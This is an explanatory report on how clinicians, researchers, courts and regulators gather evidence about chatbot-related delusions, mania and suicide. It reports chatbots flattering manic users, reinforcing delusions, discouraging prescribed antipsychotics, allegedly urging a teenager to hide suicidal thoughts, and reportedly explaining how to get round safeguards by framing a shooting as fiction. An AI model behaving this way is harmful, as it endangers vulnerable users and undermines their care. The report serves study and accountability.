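Most people who donate a chat transcript do not donate their medical records, so researchers may not know whether the user was ill or later recovered. A psychiatrist can find out by asking the patient how certain they are of a belief, asking relatives what changed and when, testing for physical causes, and seeing whether treatment helps. Some patients also share their chat logs, so the psychiatrist can compare the chatbot's replies with the patient's symptoms at the time.

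It is much harder to judge whether someone has delusions from a written account than in person. For *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026), pairs of clinicians coded 185 accounts of harm that people had sent to the Human Line Project. The clinicians agreed only moderately on whether the person had delusions (a kappa of 0.52), possibly because many accounts were brief and did not describe how firmly the person held the belief. A psychiatrist can ask a patient about this, although psychiatrists who examine patients directly also disagree.

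Evidence from clinicians comes in four main forms:

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Case report | What happened to one patient, with a diagnosis and an outcome | How often this happens, and whether the patient would have become ill anyway |
| Case series | What several similar patients have in common | Whether those features are rarer in other patients |
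| Records study | How many patients in a known group have notes that mention a chatbot | Cases that staff did not ask about or write down |
| Clinician survey | How many of the clinicians who reply have seen such patients | How many patients there are |

### A woman looking for her brother

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional whom psychiatrists treated at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). She had a history of depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, but not of psychosis or mania.

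A woman started using GPT-4o after losing 36 hours of sleep while on call. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier, and she wondered whether he had left an AI version of himself for her to find. She spent another sleepless night giving the chatbot details about him and urging it to "unlock" more. Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced that she could communicate with her brother and that ChatGPT was testing her.

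In her chat log, ChatGPT told her that it could never replace her brother and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging, and that she was not crazy but "at the edge of something". These later replies reinforced her delusion, though the idea seems to have started with her.

Her lack of sleep, the stimulant she took for her attention disorder, and her long-standing tendency towards magical thinking could each have contributed to her psychosis. Her doctors also had not ruled out bipolar disorder. She recovered on an antipsychotic and went home after seven days.

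Three months later, she relapsed. By then her outpatient psychiatrist had stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, she was talking to ChatGPT at length again, and she had lost sleep while travelling. Doctors usually suspect a drug more strongly if symptoms return when the patient takes it again. Here several possible causes returned together, so the relapse is weak evidence that any one of them was responsible. She relapsed even though she was now using GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate".

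### Mania after psychedelic drugs

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history. He had taken a large amount of psilocybin mushrooms at a recreational event, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, and then slept about five hours in six nights. He was also under stress at work, in debt from gambling and grieving for a parent. His partner and a friend took him to an emergency department in England, where he said that his brain had been rewired and perfected and that scientists should study it.

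He later gave the psychiatrists a transcript that began after he took the drugs and continued until he was waiting for doctors to detain him. GPT-4o gave him some sensible advice, such as to sleep and not to quit his job without a plan, but most of its replies were flattering. When he asked if he had "completed life", it told him that he had completed "Level 1 of Enlightenment". When he asked what mania was, it replied that people with mania usually lose insight, and it treated his question as a sign of strength.

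GPT-4o also discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic the emergency doctors had prescribed. He refused it and cited advice from a chatbot. This links a reply to its consequences unusually directly, because the advice is in the log and the patient gave it as a reason. But he refused olanzapine again during a later hospital stay, after agreeing to a care plan that restricted his use of chatbots, so he might have refused it the first time even without the chatbot's encouragement.

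The hospital's care plan included the instruction "no ChatGPT", and the patient improved over two weeks. He was also taking olanzapine and sleeping tablets, having therapy and no longer using drugs, so it is unclear whether the restriction helped. He called his illness a "drug, music, AI, spiritual psychosis". Shah and Morrin consider his drug use the more likely cause and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative.

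Even a transcript from the patient may be incomplete. Nothing in this one shows him asking for flattery, but he could have done so in another chat that the psychiatrists did not see.

### What the published cases have in common

*Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* covers 35 publications, in which lack of sleep, drug use, earlier mental illness and long periods of chatbot use recur. One is a case series of three autistic males, aged 14, 17 and 30, who had used ChatGPT and Character.AI intensively. The cases included mania that led to three hospital admissions, severe depression with self-harm, and a death by suicide. The series suggests that autistic people may be at particular risk, but it has no comparison group, so it can't show that their risk is higher than other people's.

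Another patient in the review, a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history, became paranoid and hallucinated after replacing table salt with sodium bromide, an idea he reportedly got from a chatbot. The causal link is more convincing than in the other cases because bromide poisoning can cause psychosis by itself. But the chatbot didn't reinforce a delusion or encourage self-harm, so the case doesn't belong in either count of harmful replies.

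Published cases are also a poor guide to how chatbots usually respond to people with psychosis. A psychiatrist has little reason to write up a patient whose chatbot told him to see a doctor, particularly if he then did so and recovered.

### Searching the records of 53,974 Danish patients

A records study avoids this selection by including every patient in a health service. In Denmark, Søren Dinesen Østergaard's research group searched the notes of everyone who had contact with one region's psychiatric services between September 2022 and June 2025. Aarhus University's *New research* summarises the study, published in *Acta Psychiatrica Scandinavica*.

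The researchers searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and ten alternative spellings of each, which they generated with ChatGPT. Two of them then independently read every matching note and decided whether the patient's chatbot use might have been harmful. They discussed disagreements until they reached a consensus.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---:|
| Patients | 53,974 |
| Notes | 10,712,856 |
| Notes with a search term | 181 |
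| Patients with such a note | 126 |
| Patients with potentially harmful use | 38 |
| Patients with seemingly constructive use | 32 |

Of the 38 patients with potentially harmful use, 11 had delusions, six had suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and five had an eating disorder. The remaining categories, such as mania and obsessions, each had fewer than five patients, and the researchers withheld the exact numbers to avoid identifying anyone. The constructive uses included learning about an illness, talking through problems and relieving loneliness.

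A case could count as "potentially harmful" even if the chatbot wrote nothing wrong, for example if the chatbot became the subject of a patient's delusions or if a patient asked it about suicide methods. The 11 and the six are therefore not counts of cases in which a chatbot reinforced delusions or encouraged self-harm, respectively.

Dividing 38 by 53,974 gives 0.07%, which matches OpenAI's estimate of the share of weekly users with signs of psychosis or mania, although the two figures measure different things. The researchers warn against reading their result as an incidence rate (new cases in a population over a given period). Staff did not routinely ask patients about chatbots, so a case could enter the records only if someone happened to mention chatbot use and a staff member wrote it down. The 22 search terms would also have missed a note saying that a patient talked to Replika or Gemini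 all night.

Staff in the study appear to have recorded very little of their patients' chatbot use. Only 126 patients (0.23%) had any note containing a search term, even though half the patients were 27 or younger and ChatGPT was available for most of the period. The number of notes mentioning chatbots rose over time, but Aarhus University quotes Østergaard as saying that greater awareness among staff probably explained part of the increase.

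Østergaard calls the 38 cases "the tip of the iceberg". He is probably right that the search missed many patients, but some of the 38 might have become just as ill without a chatbot. The study cannot show how many, so the number of patients harmed by chatbots could be much higher than 38 or, in principle, lower.

### A larger study in Tennessee

Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center began a similar search after seeing more patients arrive with delusions related to AI, according to Psychiatric News. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026. They kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder and found 73 whose notes contained a relevant mention of AI.

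They divided these patients into three groups. In 28 patients, chatbot use had made the psychosis worse, according to their notes. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use, and 17 had used a chatbot for something unrelated, such as finding recipes. The 28 patients in the first group were 0.013% of everyone who had received mental health care. This figure has the same weakness as the Danish one, because it depends on what staff asked and wrote down. It also leaves out anyone who was suicidal but not psychotic, so the study cannot show how often chatbots encourage self-harm.

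Bergson and colleagues then judged what role the chatbot had played in each of the 28 cases:

| Role | Meaning | Patients |
|---|---|---:|
| Amplifier | Worsened existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas | 18 |
| Object | Became the subject of the delusion | 6 |
| Catalyst | Set off symptoms in a previously healthy person | 3 |
| Coauthor | Developed a harmful story with the patient over many exchanges | 0 |
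| None of these | | 1 |

These judgements came from clinicians' notes, not chat logs. Coauthoring is difficult to recognise without reading the conversation, so finding no cases is weak evidence that it is rare.

Seventeen of the 28 patients (61%) were having their first psychotic episode, compared with three of the 17 with unrelated use (18%) and eight of the 28 with delusions about AI but no documented use (29%). Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable to chatbots early in a psychotic illness. The difference could also arise because doctors investigating a first episode are more likely to look for a trigger and record chatbot use as one, whereas patients can mention unrelated use, such as asking a chatbot for recipes, at any appointment.

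### What clinicians report in surveys

The American Psychological Association's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals* reports on an April 2026 survey of 1,242 licensed psychologists. More than three-quarters had patients who discussed AI in therapy. Among psychologists whose patients used AI for therapy or companionship, 36% said patients were becoming dependent on a chatbot to some degree, and 15% said patients were developing distorted thinking or delusions. Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI* explains that both percentages apply only to this group.

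The 15% is a share of psychologists, not patients. Suppose 100 psychologists each have 50 patients, and 15 of the psychologists have each seen one patient develop delusions. Then 15% of the psychologists would report a case, but only 0.3% of the patients would have had delusions. "Distorted thinking" is also much broader than delusions and could include an anxious patient's habit of always expecting the worst.

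The response rate was 6.3%. The American Psychological Association gives a sample of more than 22,000 psychologists, but epocrates, a medical information service, reports that more than 19,700 received invitations, and the response rate fits the epocrates figure. The association invited psychologists at random, but those who had seen a patient come to harm may have been more willing to reply. The survey also found that 97% thought chatbots may inadvertently reinforce negative behaviour or delusional beliefs, but this result reflects opinions about what could happen and doesn't count cases.

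In a survey that received 97 submissions, the Society of Digital Psychiatry asked its members if they had treated cases where "patient beliefs or symptoms were influenced by interactions with AI or chatbots". One published result does not match this question. JMIR Publications reports that 31 of the 93 who answered had encountered someone using AI for mental health purposes, either directly or through a close colleague. A patient who asked ChatGPT for breathing exercises would fit that result but not necessarily the question. Two colleagues could also have reported the same patient.

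More than 2,000 psychiatrists responded to a survey by the American Psychiatric Association. The highlights in *How AI is Being Used in Psychiatry* (2026) cover the psychiatrists' own use of AI and their views on its risks and regulation, but don't include how many of their patients came to harm. The New York Times also heard from more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists, whose accounts were overwhelmingly negative, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization*. Such accounts can alert other clinicians to a problem, but they have no denominator, so they can't be used to calculate how often it occurs.

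Researchers can learn more by asking every patient. In *AI-Related Stress and Suicidal Tendencies in a Primary Care Cohort*, two clinicians at a Nigerian clinic asked all 28 patients in an audit about stress related to technology and AI. Three (11%) said that their suicidal thoughts had worsened after upsetting exchanges with a chatbot. That is roughly 1,000 times the share of Danish patients with potentially harmful chatbot use related to suicide or self-harm, but the sample is tiny and the clinic's patients may be very different. The three patients had felt rejected or invalidated by the chatbot, and a classifier for self-harm encouragement would probably miss this kind of harm.

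Diel, Weber and colleagues (2026) used a similar design in *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, collecting data from consecutive patients at a German outpatient clinic over six months. If every clinic asked the same questions at a first appointment, studies of health records would no longer depend on who happened to mention a chatbot.

### Which came first?

Heavy chatbot use may be an early symptom of psychosis or mania rather than a cause. Karthik Sarma, a UCSF psychiatrist who helped treat the woman looking for her brother, compares it to a patient taking a lot of showers when becoming manic, where the showers do not cause the mania. In *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* (López González), Sarma also says chatbots might instead trigger psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well, or make an illness start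 sooner or become more severe in people already prone to it.

The first possibility is worth taking seriously. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* reports that people in the early stages of a first psychotic episode often used search engines to look up their delusional perceptions. They may now ask a chatbot instead. Mania can also leave someone awake, talkative and full of ideas at 4 a.m., when only a chatbot is available.

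Surveys at a single point in time cannot show whether heavy AI use or suicidal thoughts came first. Ueda (2026) found that the odds of being a heavy AI user were 2.4 times as high among people with suicidal thoughts as among others, after adjusting for other differences. This association would be expected in either case.

**Dates.** Suppose the man who believed his neighbours were signalling with their porch lights had covered his windows in March and first used the chatbot in May. The chatbot could not have started his delusion, though it could have made it worse. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a real case with this order of events. A 19-year-old man already believed that online media contained coded messages for him when doctors diagnosed psychosis and prescribed an antipsychotic. He later began spending most evenings with a chatbot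 he called Noah, which encouraged him to skip doses and may have delayed his recovery.

The order of events is less clear in *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026), which describes a 13-year-old girl who came to hospital with mania. Her chat log began three months earlier, but her parents had noticed insomnia and bizarre behaviour for only a week. When she asked about past lives, the chatbot's replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. This sequence is consistent with the chatbot helping to cause her mania, but she also had a family history of mood disorder, probably had a viral infection and had been consuming energy drinks. She became depressed about two months later and was diagnosed with bipolar disorder, so she might have become manic without the chatbot.

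A patient in a first psychotic episode may have had other psychiatric problems before. Of the 28 patients at Vanderbilt whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use, 17 were in a first episode and 16 had previously been in a psychiatric hospital. At least five were therefore in both groups, presumably because they had earlier been in hospital for something other than psychosis.

A log can show whether a belief first appeared in the user's messages or the chatbot's. If a user asks a neutral question about family history and the chatbot replies that the user has inherited special powers, the chatbot has introduced the idea. If the user arrives already holding the belief, the chatbot can at most have reinforced it. The log has to be complete, because the belief may have developed in an earlier chat. Even a complete log may not show whether the belief came from a website or a conversation with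 a friend.

Message times can show when someone stopped sleeping. If a user starts sleeping less before the conversations become long, illness is a more likely explanation for the heavy use. If long conversations come first, the chatbot could have contributed by keeping the user awake, whatever it wrote. The 13-year-old later recalled staying up for five hours at night talking to the chatbot. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* notes that disrupted sleep, withdrawal from other people and compulsive use may all precede a serious deterioration. Researchers need to follow changes over time, because a log from the day of the crisis would show all three at once.

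A chatbot is a plausible cause if symptoms ease whenever a person stops using it and return whenever the person starts again, with sleep and medication unchanged. None of these cases meets that condition, because doctors treating a dangerous illness change several things at once. The 19-year-old improved after switching to a long-acting injection, which Noah could not persuade him to skip, but he was also using the chatbot less and spending more time in social groups.

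UCSF and Stanford University planned to begin a study in 2026 that would bring together evidence these cases mostly lack. According to López González, the researchers will compare patients' chat logs with their psychiatric histories and treatment records. They hope to find markers that predict a crisis, which companies could use to restrict access to a chatbot or, for children, to alert parents. They have not yet reported results. As with the donated transcripts, they will also need logs from equally heavy users who stayed well.

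## What courts and regulators can compel

Patients and families may be able to share the chat, but not the risk scores that the company's classifiers gave it or the messages in which employees discussed what to do about it. A court can order the company to hand over all three, and some regulators have similar powers.

### How discovery works

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand evidence from the other before trial, a stage known as discovery. Suppose the man who resigned to work on prime numbers recovers and sues the chatbot's developer. Discovery would go roughly like this:

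1. Preservation: Once the developer can reasonably expect a lawsuit, it has to stop deleting records that might matter, such as his chats, their classifier scores and staff emails about flattering replies. Chats that he deleted a year earlier may already be gone.
2. Requests: His lawyers list the documents they want. The developer can object that some are irrelevant, or would cost too much to find for a case of this size. If the lawyers cannot agree, the judge decides.
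3. Protective order: The judge limits who may read the documents and why. Usually the lawyers and their expert witnesses may use them only for the lawsuit, so a psychiatrist who advised on the case could not publish a study of them.
4. Redaction: The lawyers black out details that readers don't need, such as his sister's phone number.
5. Unsealing: The public can read a document only if someone files it with the court. The developer can ask the judge to seal it, and the other side or a newspaper can ask the judge to unseal it.

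Most of what a company hands over never reaches the fifth step. The public usually reads the complaint first, which is the document that opens a lawsuit. It contains untested allegations that the plaintiff's lawyers select, often before any discovery. A document produced in discovery is better evidence because it is the company's own record, though a single email can still mislead. A finding is a decision by a judge or jury on disputed facts, after both sides have presented their evidence.

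In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over the suicide of a 14-year-old who had used Character.AI, the judge treated the app as a product and let the claims go ahead (K&L Gates, *AI Product Liability*, 2026). At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's facts are true and decides only whether the law would offer a remedy, so the ruling is not evidence that the chatbot contributed to the boy's death.

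### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with GPT-4o. His parents sued OpenAI that August. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) quotes long passages of their complaint. Adam first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and later told it about his suicidal thoughts. His parents allege that it urged him to keep these thoughts from his family, described them as understandable and gave him technical help. If the quotations are accurate, these replies count as encouraging self-harm.

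The complaint also includes counts from Adam's chats:

| Feature | Number alleged |
|---|---:|
| Messages flagged for self-harm | 377 |
| Flagged with more than 50% confidence | 181 |
| Flagged with more than 90% confidence | 23 |
| Mentions of suicide by Adam | 213 |
| Mentions of suicide by ChatGPT | 1,275 |

If these numbers are right, a badly chosen threshold cannot explain why nobody stepped in. A developer that acted only on scores above 90% would have had 23 chances to do so, and one that acted on scores above 50% would have had 181. Flags also rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. A rule triggered by ten flags in a week would have caught this rise without relying on any single score.

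According to the complaint, the last photograph Adam uploaded, on the day he died, scored 0% for self-harm risk on OpenAI's Moderation API, a tool that rates text and images for harmful content. The earlier conversation made the photograph's meaning plain, but a classifier that scores one image at a time cannot use that context.

It matters when the scores were calculated. The family's lawyers describe OpenAI's systems as tracking Adam's conversations in real time. But the scores could have been calculated later, because OpenAI offers the Moderation API to outside developers and anyone with a chat history can run it through the tool. If OpenAI's systems produced the scores at the time, the company had 377 warnings about Adam. If someone produced them after his death, they show that OpenAI had a tool that could have spotted the danger, much as Steven Adler's test did for Allan Brooks's chats.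 The family can ask for OpenAI's internal logs in discovery, which should show when the scores were calculated.

OpenAI responded in November 2025 that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that a full reading of his chats shows the chatbot did not cause his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company added that Adam had told ChatGPT about significant risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, that began several years before he first used it.

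Both sides' numbers could be correct. ChatGPT's 1,275 mentions of suicide probably include many of the replies that OpenAI counts as directions to seek help, because a reply that names a suicide hotline mentions suicide. Subtracting 100 from the 377 flagged messages doesn't show how many warnings went unanswered, because ChatGPT may have written some of those messages. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts are relevant to the cause of his death, but if anything they made a harmful reply more dangerous.

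OpenAI's figure also helps the family in one respect, because a chatbot that suggests help 100 times has in some sense detected a crisis each time, and the conversations still went on. The chats seem to show that the system could detect danger but do little about it beyond repeating its advice, since in April 2025 OpenAI had no way to alert a parent or friend. It introduced parental controls that September and Trusted Contact the following May.

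No judge or jury has decided whether ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In February 2026, a judge grouped the Raines' suit with 11 others for joint handling in San Francisco (San Francisco Superior Court, *Order Re*, 2026). OpenAI supported the grouping and the Raines opposed it. The order paused all 12 cases until a new judge took over. It also barred discovery motions during the pause, but lawyers still had to try to resolve disputes over documents they had already requested.

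The group had grown to about two dozen suits by July, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50 (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In August, Judge Ethan Schulman appointed lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). By 1 December there were 33 suits (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). The two sides still dispute whether ChatGPT is a product, which would expose OpenAI to strict liability for defects, or a service, as OpenAI maintains.

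### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then herself. The case has revealed more than any other about what happens inside a company after a classifier raises a flag, although violence towards others is a different harm from delusion reinforcement or self-harm encouragement.

OpenAI's automated systems had flagged Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025, eight months before the shooting. Over several days she had described scenarios involving gun violence, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation. About a dozen employees discussed whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not report it, because it saw no "credible or imminent plan for serious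 physical harm to others", according to the company's words quoted in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Van Rootselaar then opened a second account, which OpenAI says it learned of only after the shooting, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

OpenAI has confirmed the flag, the ban, the decision not to call the police and the second account. Sam Altman, its chief executive, has apologised to the town for not alerting the police. Michigan Public's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026) describes seven lawsuits filed in April, one of which also alleges that the safety team urged managers to notify the authorities and that the managers refused. Press reports of a debate among staff make this plausible, but OpenAI's internal messages would be much better evidence.

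In Adam Raine's case, the family alleges that flags led to no effective action. In this case, the flag reached human reviewers and the company banned the user, who returned anyway. A ban can make monitoring harder, because a system that looks for patterns across a user's conversations starts with no history if it does not link the new account to the banned user.

Two weeks after the shooting, OpenAI said it would have referred the messages to the police under its newer policy, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages* (2026). With a lower threshold for referral, the company would also refer more harmless people, including novelists. The Tumbler Ridge case does not show how many, because it concerns a single account that is now known to have been dangerous.

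The lawsuits could also affect how closely companies monitor conversations. In a case about a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That first argument is harder to make for a company whose employees have discussed the account. If courts attach liability only to what a company knew, they will reward companies that don't monitor conversations. But companies can also be sued for reviewing them. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports on a proposed class action in which two users accuse OpenAI of letting outside contractors read conversations without consent.

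On 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). The chats were already in the court's file, and OpenAI wanted to keep them sealed from the public. The judge held that OpenAI had not shown the specific, compelling reasons the law requires, and she set the release for 8 December.

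OpenAI had cited the continuing police investigation and British Columbia's privacy law as reasons for secrecy, but the police had not asked for it and the province opposed it. OpenAI also relied on the Stored Communications Act, an American law that limits when companies can disclose the contents of users' electronic communications. The judge found that OpenAI had not shown that the act applies to ChatGPT. If other courts agree, one of the main legal objections to producing chat records will be much weaker.

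Much of the material was already public. Mother Jones, an American magazine, had published excerpts in which ChatGPT reportedly praised an ammunition device that Van Rootselaar had made and explained how to get round its safeguards by presenting a shooting as fiction. Readers will soon be able to check some of these excerpts against the full chats, but the judge allowed the parties to withhold passages with practical advice on weapons and explosives for now. Withholding them is sensible, but it removes some of the replies that matter most for judging how ChatGPT behaved.

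The judge refused the plaintiffs' request to hide possible sexual content. She reasoned that ChatGPT's replies to someone who had identified herself as a minor with mental health problems were a central issue in the case. Her ruling on what the public may read does not decide whether OpenAI was negligent.

### Twenty million logs in a copyright case

Both of these cases concern one person's conversations. A copyright dispute has shown that a court can also order a company to produce a large random sample of users' conversations. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI in New York, partly because they believe ChatGPT reproduces their articles. To find out how often it does, they need conversations from many users.

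The dispute began in May 2025, when Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep chats it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had chosen to delete. One user compared the order to mass surveillance and tried to join the case to object, but the judge refused. The obligation to keep new chats ended that September.

The publishers asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI later proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant conversations. In November 2025, Judge Wang ordered it to remove identifying details and produce all 20 million.

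OpenAI objected that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case and that the order disregarded the privacy of people not involved in it. The objection has some force, because a long conversation can identify someone even with the names removed. Judge Wang replied that three safeguards were enough: the sample was a small part of the tens of billions of conversations OpenAI held, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order would limit who could read them. Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision in January 2026. He noted that users had given their messages to OpenAI voluntarily, unlike people whose phone calls the government secretly records.

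A sample of this size would be extremely useful for studying rare harms. Suppose researchers graded one reply from each conversation, and the rates that Williams and colleagues found for GPT-5.4 applied:

| Harmful reply | Rate per 100,000 | Expected in 700,000 conversations | Expected in 20 million |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reinforces delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 5.2 | 36 | 1,040 |
| Unsafe assistance with self-harm or suicide | 3.7 | 26 | 740 |

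With 1,040 cases, the margin of error from sampling alone would be about 6%, compared with about a third for 36. The true numbers could be higher, because the logs come from older models. The grader's errors would still distort the estimate, but outside experts could measure them by reading the conversations, which they cannot do in usage analytics.

The publishers' experts are not allowed to use the sample this way, because the protective order limits their use of it to the copyright case. A random sample of conversations would also miss most harm that builds up across several chats. If OpenAI held 20 billion conversations, the sample would contain one in 1,000, so even a person with 500 conversations would usually have at most one in it.

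Families suing OpenAI could ask for a similar sample to show how often ChatGPT gives harmful replies. Another judge would not have to follow the New York decision, and might consider strangers' conversations less relevant to one person's death than to a copyright claim. But OpenAI could no longer argue that producing millions of de-identified chats is unworkable.

### Which conversations reach a court

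Deaths are heavily overrepresented among the lawsuits. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists eight suits described by the lawyers who asked for the San Francisco cases to be grouped. Five were over deaths, and the other three plaintiffs, including Brooks, were alive. Nearly everyone who receives a harmful reply survives, so a sample of lawsuits cannot show how often such replies end in death.

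People who still hold a delusion are unlikely to report it or sue over it, but some sue after they recover. In July 2026 a Californian with bipolar disorder alleged that ChatGPT had deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*.

Lawyers then choose among the people who come to them. Edelson (2026), which represents the Raines and the Tumbler Ridge families, explains on its website who may have a claim. A firm paid out of damages has good reason to prefer cases in which someone died and the chat log is complete.

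A family can check what a chatbot said only if the log survives and they can read it. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. The Lebanese authorities examined his devices, and his family heard nothing for three months, according to Focal News. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, his father said he later counted 32 uses of "eudaimonia", an ancient Greek idea of a good life, and "flourishing" in three of his son's ChatGPT sessions. The count alone is weak evidence, because a harmless conversation about Greek philosophy might use the words just as often. The more serious allegation is that ChatGPT romanticised death after Mathias had asked whether he should kill himself, and checking that requires the surrounding messages.

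Each side in a lawsuit chooses which chat excerpts to quote. If a log of 10,000 replies contained 100 that urged the user to seek help and 20 that encouraged self-harm, the family could quote only the 20 in its complaint, and the company could quote only the 100 in its answer. Every quotation would be accurate, but a reader of either document would badly misjudge what the chatbot usually wrote. In the Raine case, OpenAI filed the full transcripts under seal, so outsiders cannot check either side's selection.

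Some chatbot replies are harmful in any context. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) quotes ChatGPT's apparent farewell to Zane Shamblin, 23, on the morning of his death. After he indicated that it was time to end his life, the chatbot told him to rest easy and that he had done well. The rest of the log might change a jury's view of what caused his death, but it could hardly make this reply safe. Excerpts can therefore establish that a chatbot gave a harmful reply, but not how often it gives such replies.

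One set of conversations can also lead to two lawsuits, so a count of lawsuits can overstate the number of cases. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself after using ChatGPT. A suit in state court concerns her death, and another in federal court concerns his. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused in April 2026 to halt the federal suit.

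Many lawsuits end in a settlement, without a trial or findings. The terms are usually confidential, and documents under a protective order normally stay secret. Settling is a sensible choice for a grieving family, but it leaves researchers with less evidence. Michigan Public reported in April 2026 that a suit against Character.AI over a teenager's suicide was in settlement talks.

Jurors in a civil case generally decide the narrow question of whether a company's conduct more likely than not contributed to one person's injury. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told Michigan Public that the causes of an atrocity are often unclear, and he regards these suits as an attempt to regulate speech. A jury may still have far better evidence about one person than any researcher, because it can examine the complete chat, medical records and relatives' sworn testimony together.

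### Compulsion without a lawsuit

Regulators do not have to wait for an injured person to sue. Six measures differ greatly in what they produce and who can see it:

| Measure | Information | Recipient | Start | Chatbots covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | Yearly number of crisis referrals, and safety protocols | State Office of Suicide Prevention, which publishes the data | First reports due July 2027 | "Companion chatbots" |
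| FTC information orders | Answers about testing, monitoring and effects on minors | FTC | September 2025 | Those of seven named companies |
| Letter from state attorneys general | Voluntary commitments | Attorneys general | Replies due January 2026 | Those of 13 named companies |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Serious incidents | European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | August 2025 | Those built on the most capable models |
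| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incidents | National authorities | August 2026 in the original act; in 2025 the Commission proposed a delay for most systems to December 2027 | Few |
| EU Digital Services Act | Internal data for approved studies | Vetted researchers | October 2025 | Only services that the Commission designates as very large |

SB 243, which California's governor signed in October 2025, is the only one of these measures that will regularly produce a public statistic. Operators will have to report how many times they referred a user to a crisis service in the previous year, and describe how they detect suicidal thoughts and prevent harmful replies about suicide. The reports may not include personal information.

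The number will be hard to interpret because it counts interventions, not harmful replies. If two chatbots each had ten million equally distressed users, one that displayed a crisis line at the first sign of sadness might report 500,000 referrals, while one that waited for an explicit plan might report 50,000. The first may well be safer despite its higher number. A user who sees the message 30 times would also count 30 times, and the law does not require operators to report how many users they have or to count delusions.

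The law defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated interactions. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service. ChatGPT seems to fit the definition, since many people use it for companionship, but a developer could argue that a general assistant is a different kind of product.

In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they measure and monitor harm to children and teenagers, before and after releasing a chatbot. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information for a study without accusing anyone of an offence. The answers could include internal rates of harm that no company has published, but the FTC has to protect trade secrets and may publish only a summary. The FTC did not send orders to Anthropic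 or Microsoft, and because the orders focus on minors, the answers may reveal little about harm to adults, such as delusions.

In December 2025, more than 40 state attorneys general wrote to 13 companies about what they called "sycophantic and delusional outputs". Their letter is closer to the subject of this report than any of the laws. It asked the companies to let independent auditors test their models and publish the results without the company's approval, to record and respond to such outputs much as they would a security breach, and to notify users who had received them. A notification might reach someone who does not realise that anything is wrong. But a company that ignored the letter broke no law by doing so.

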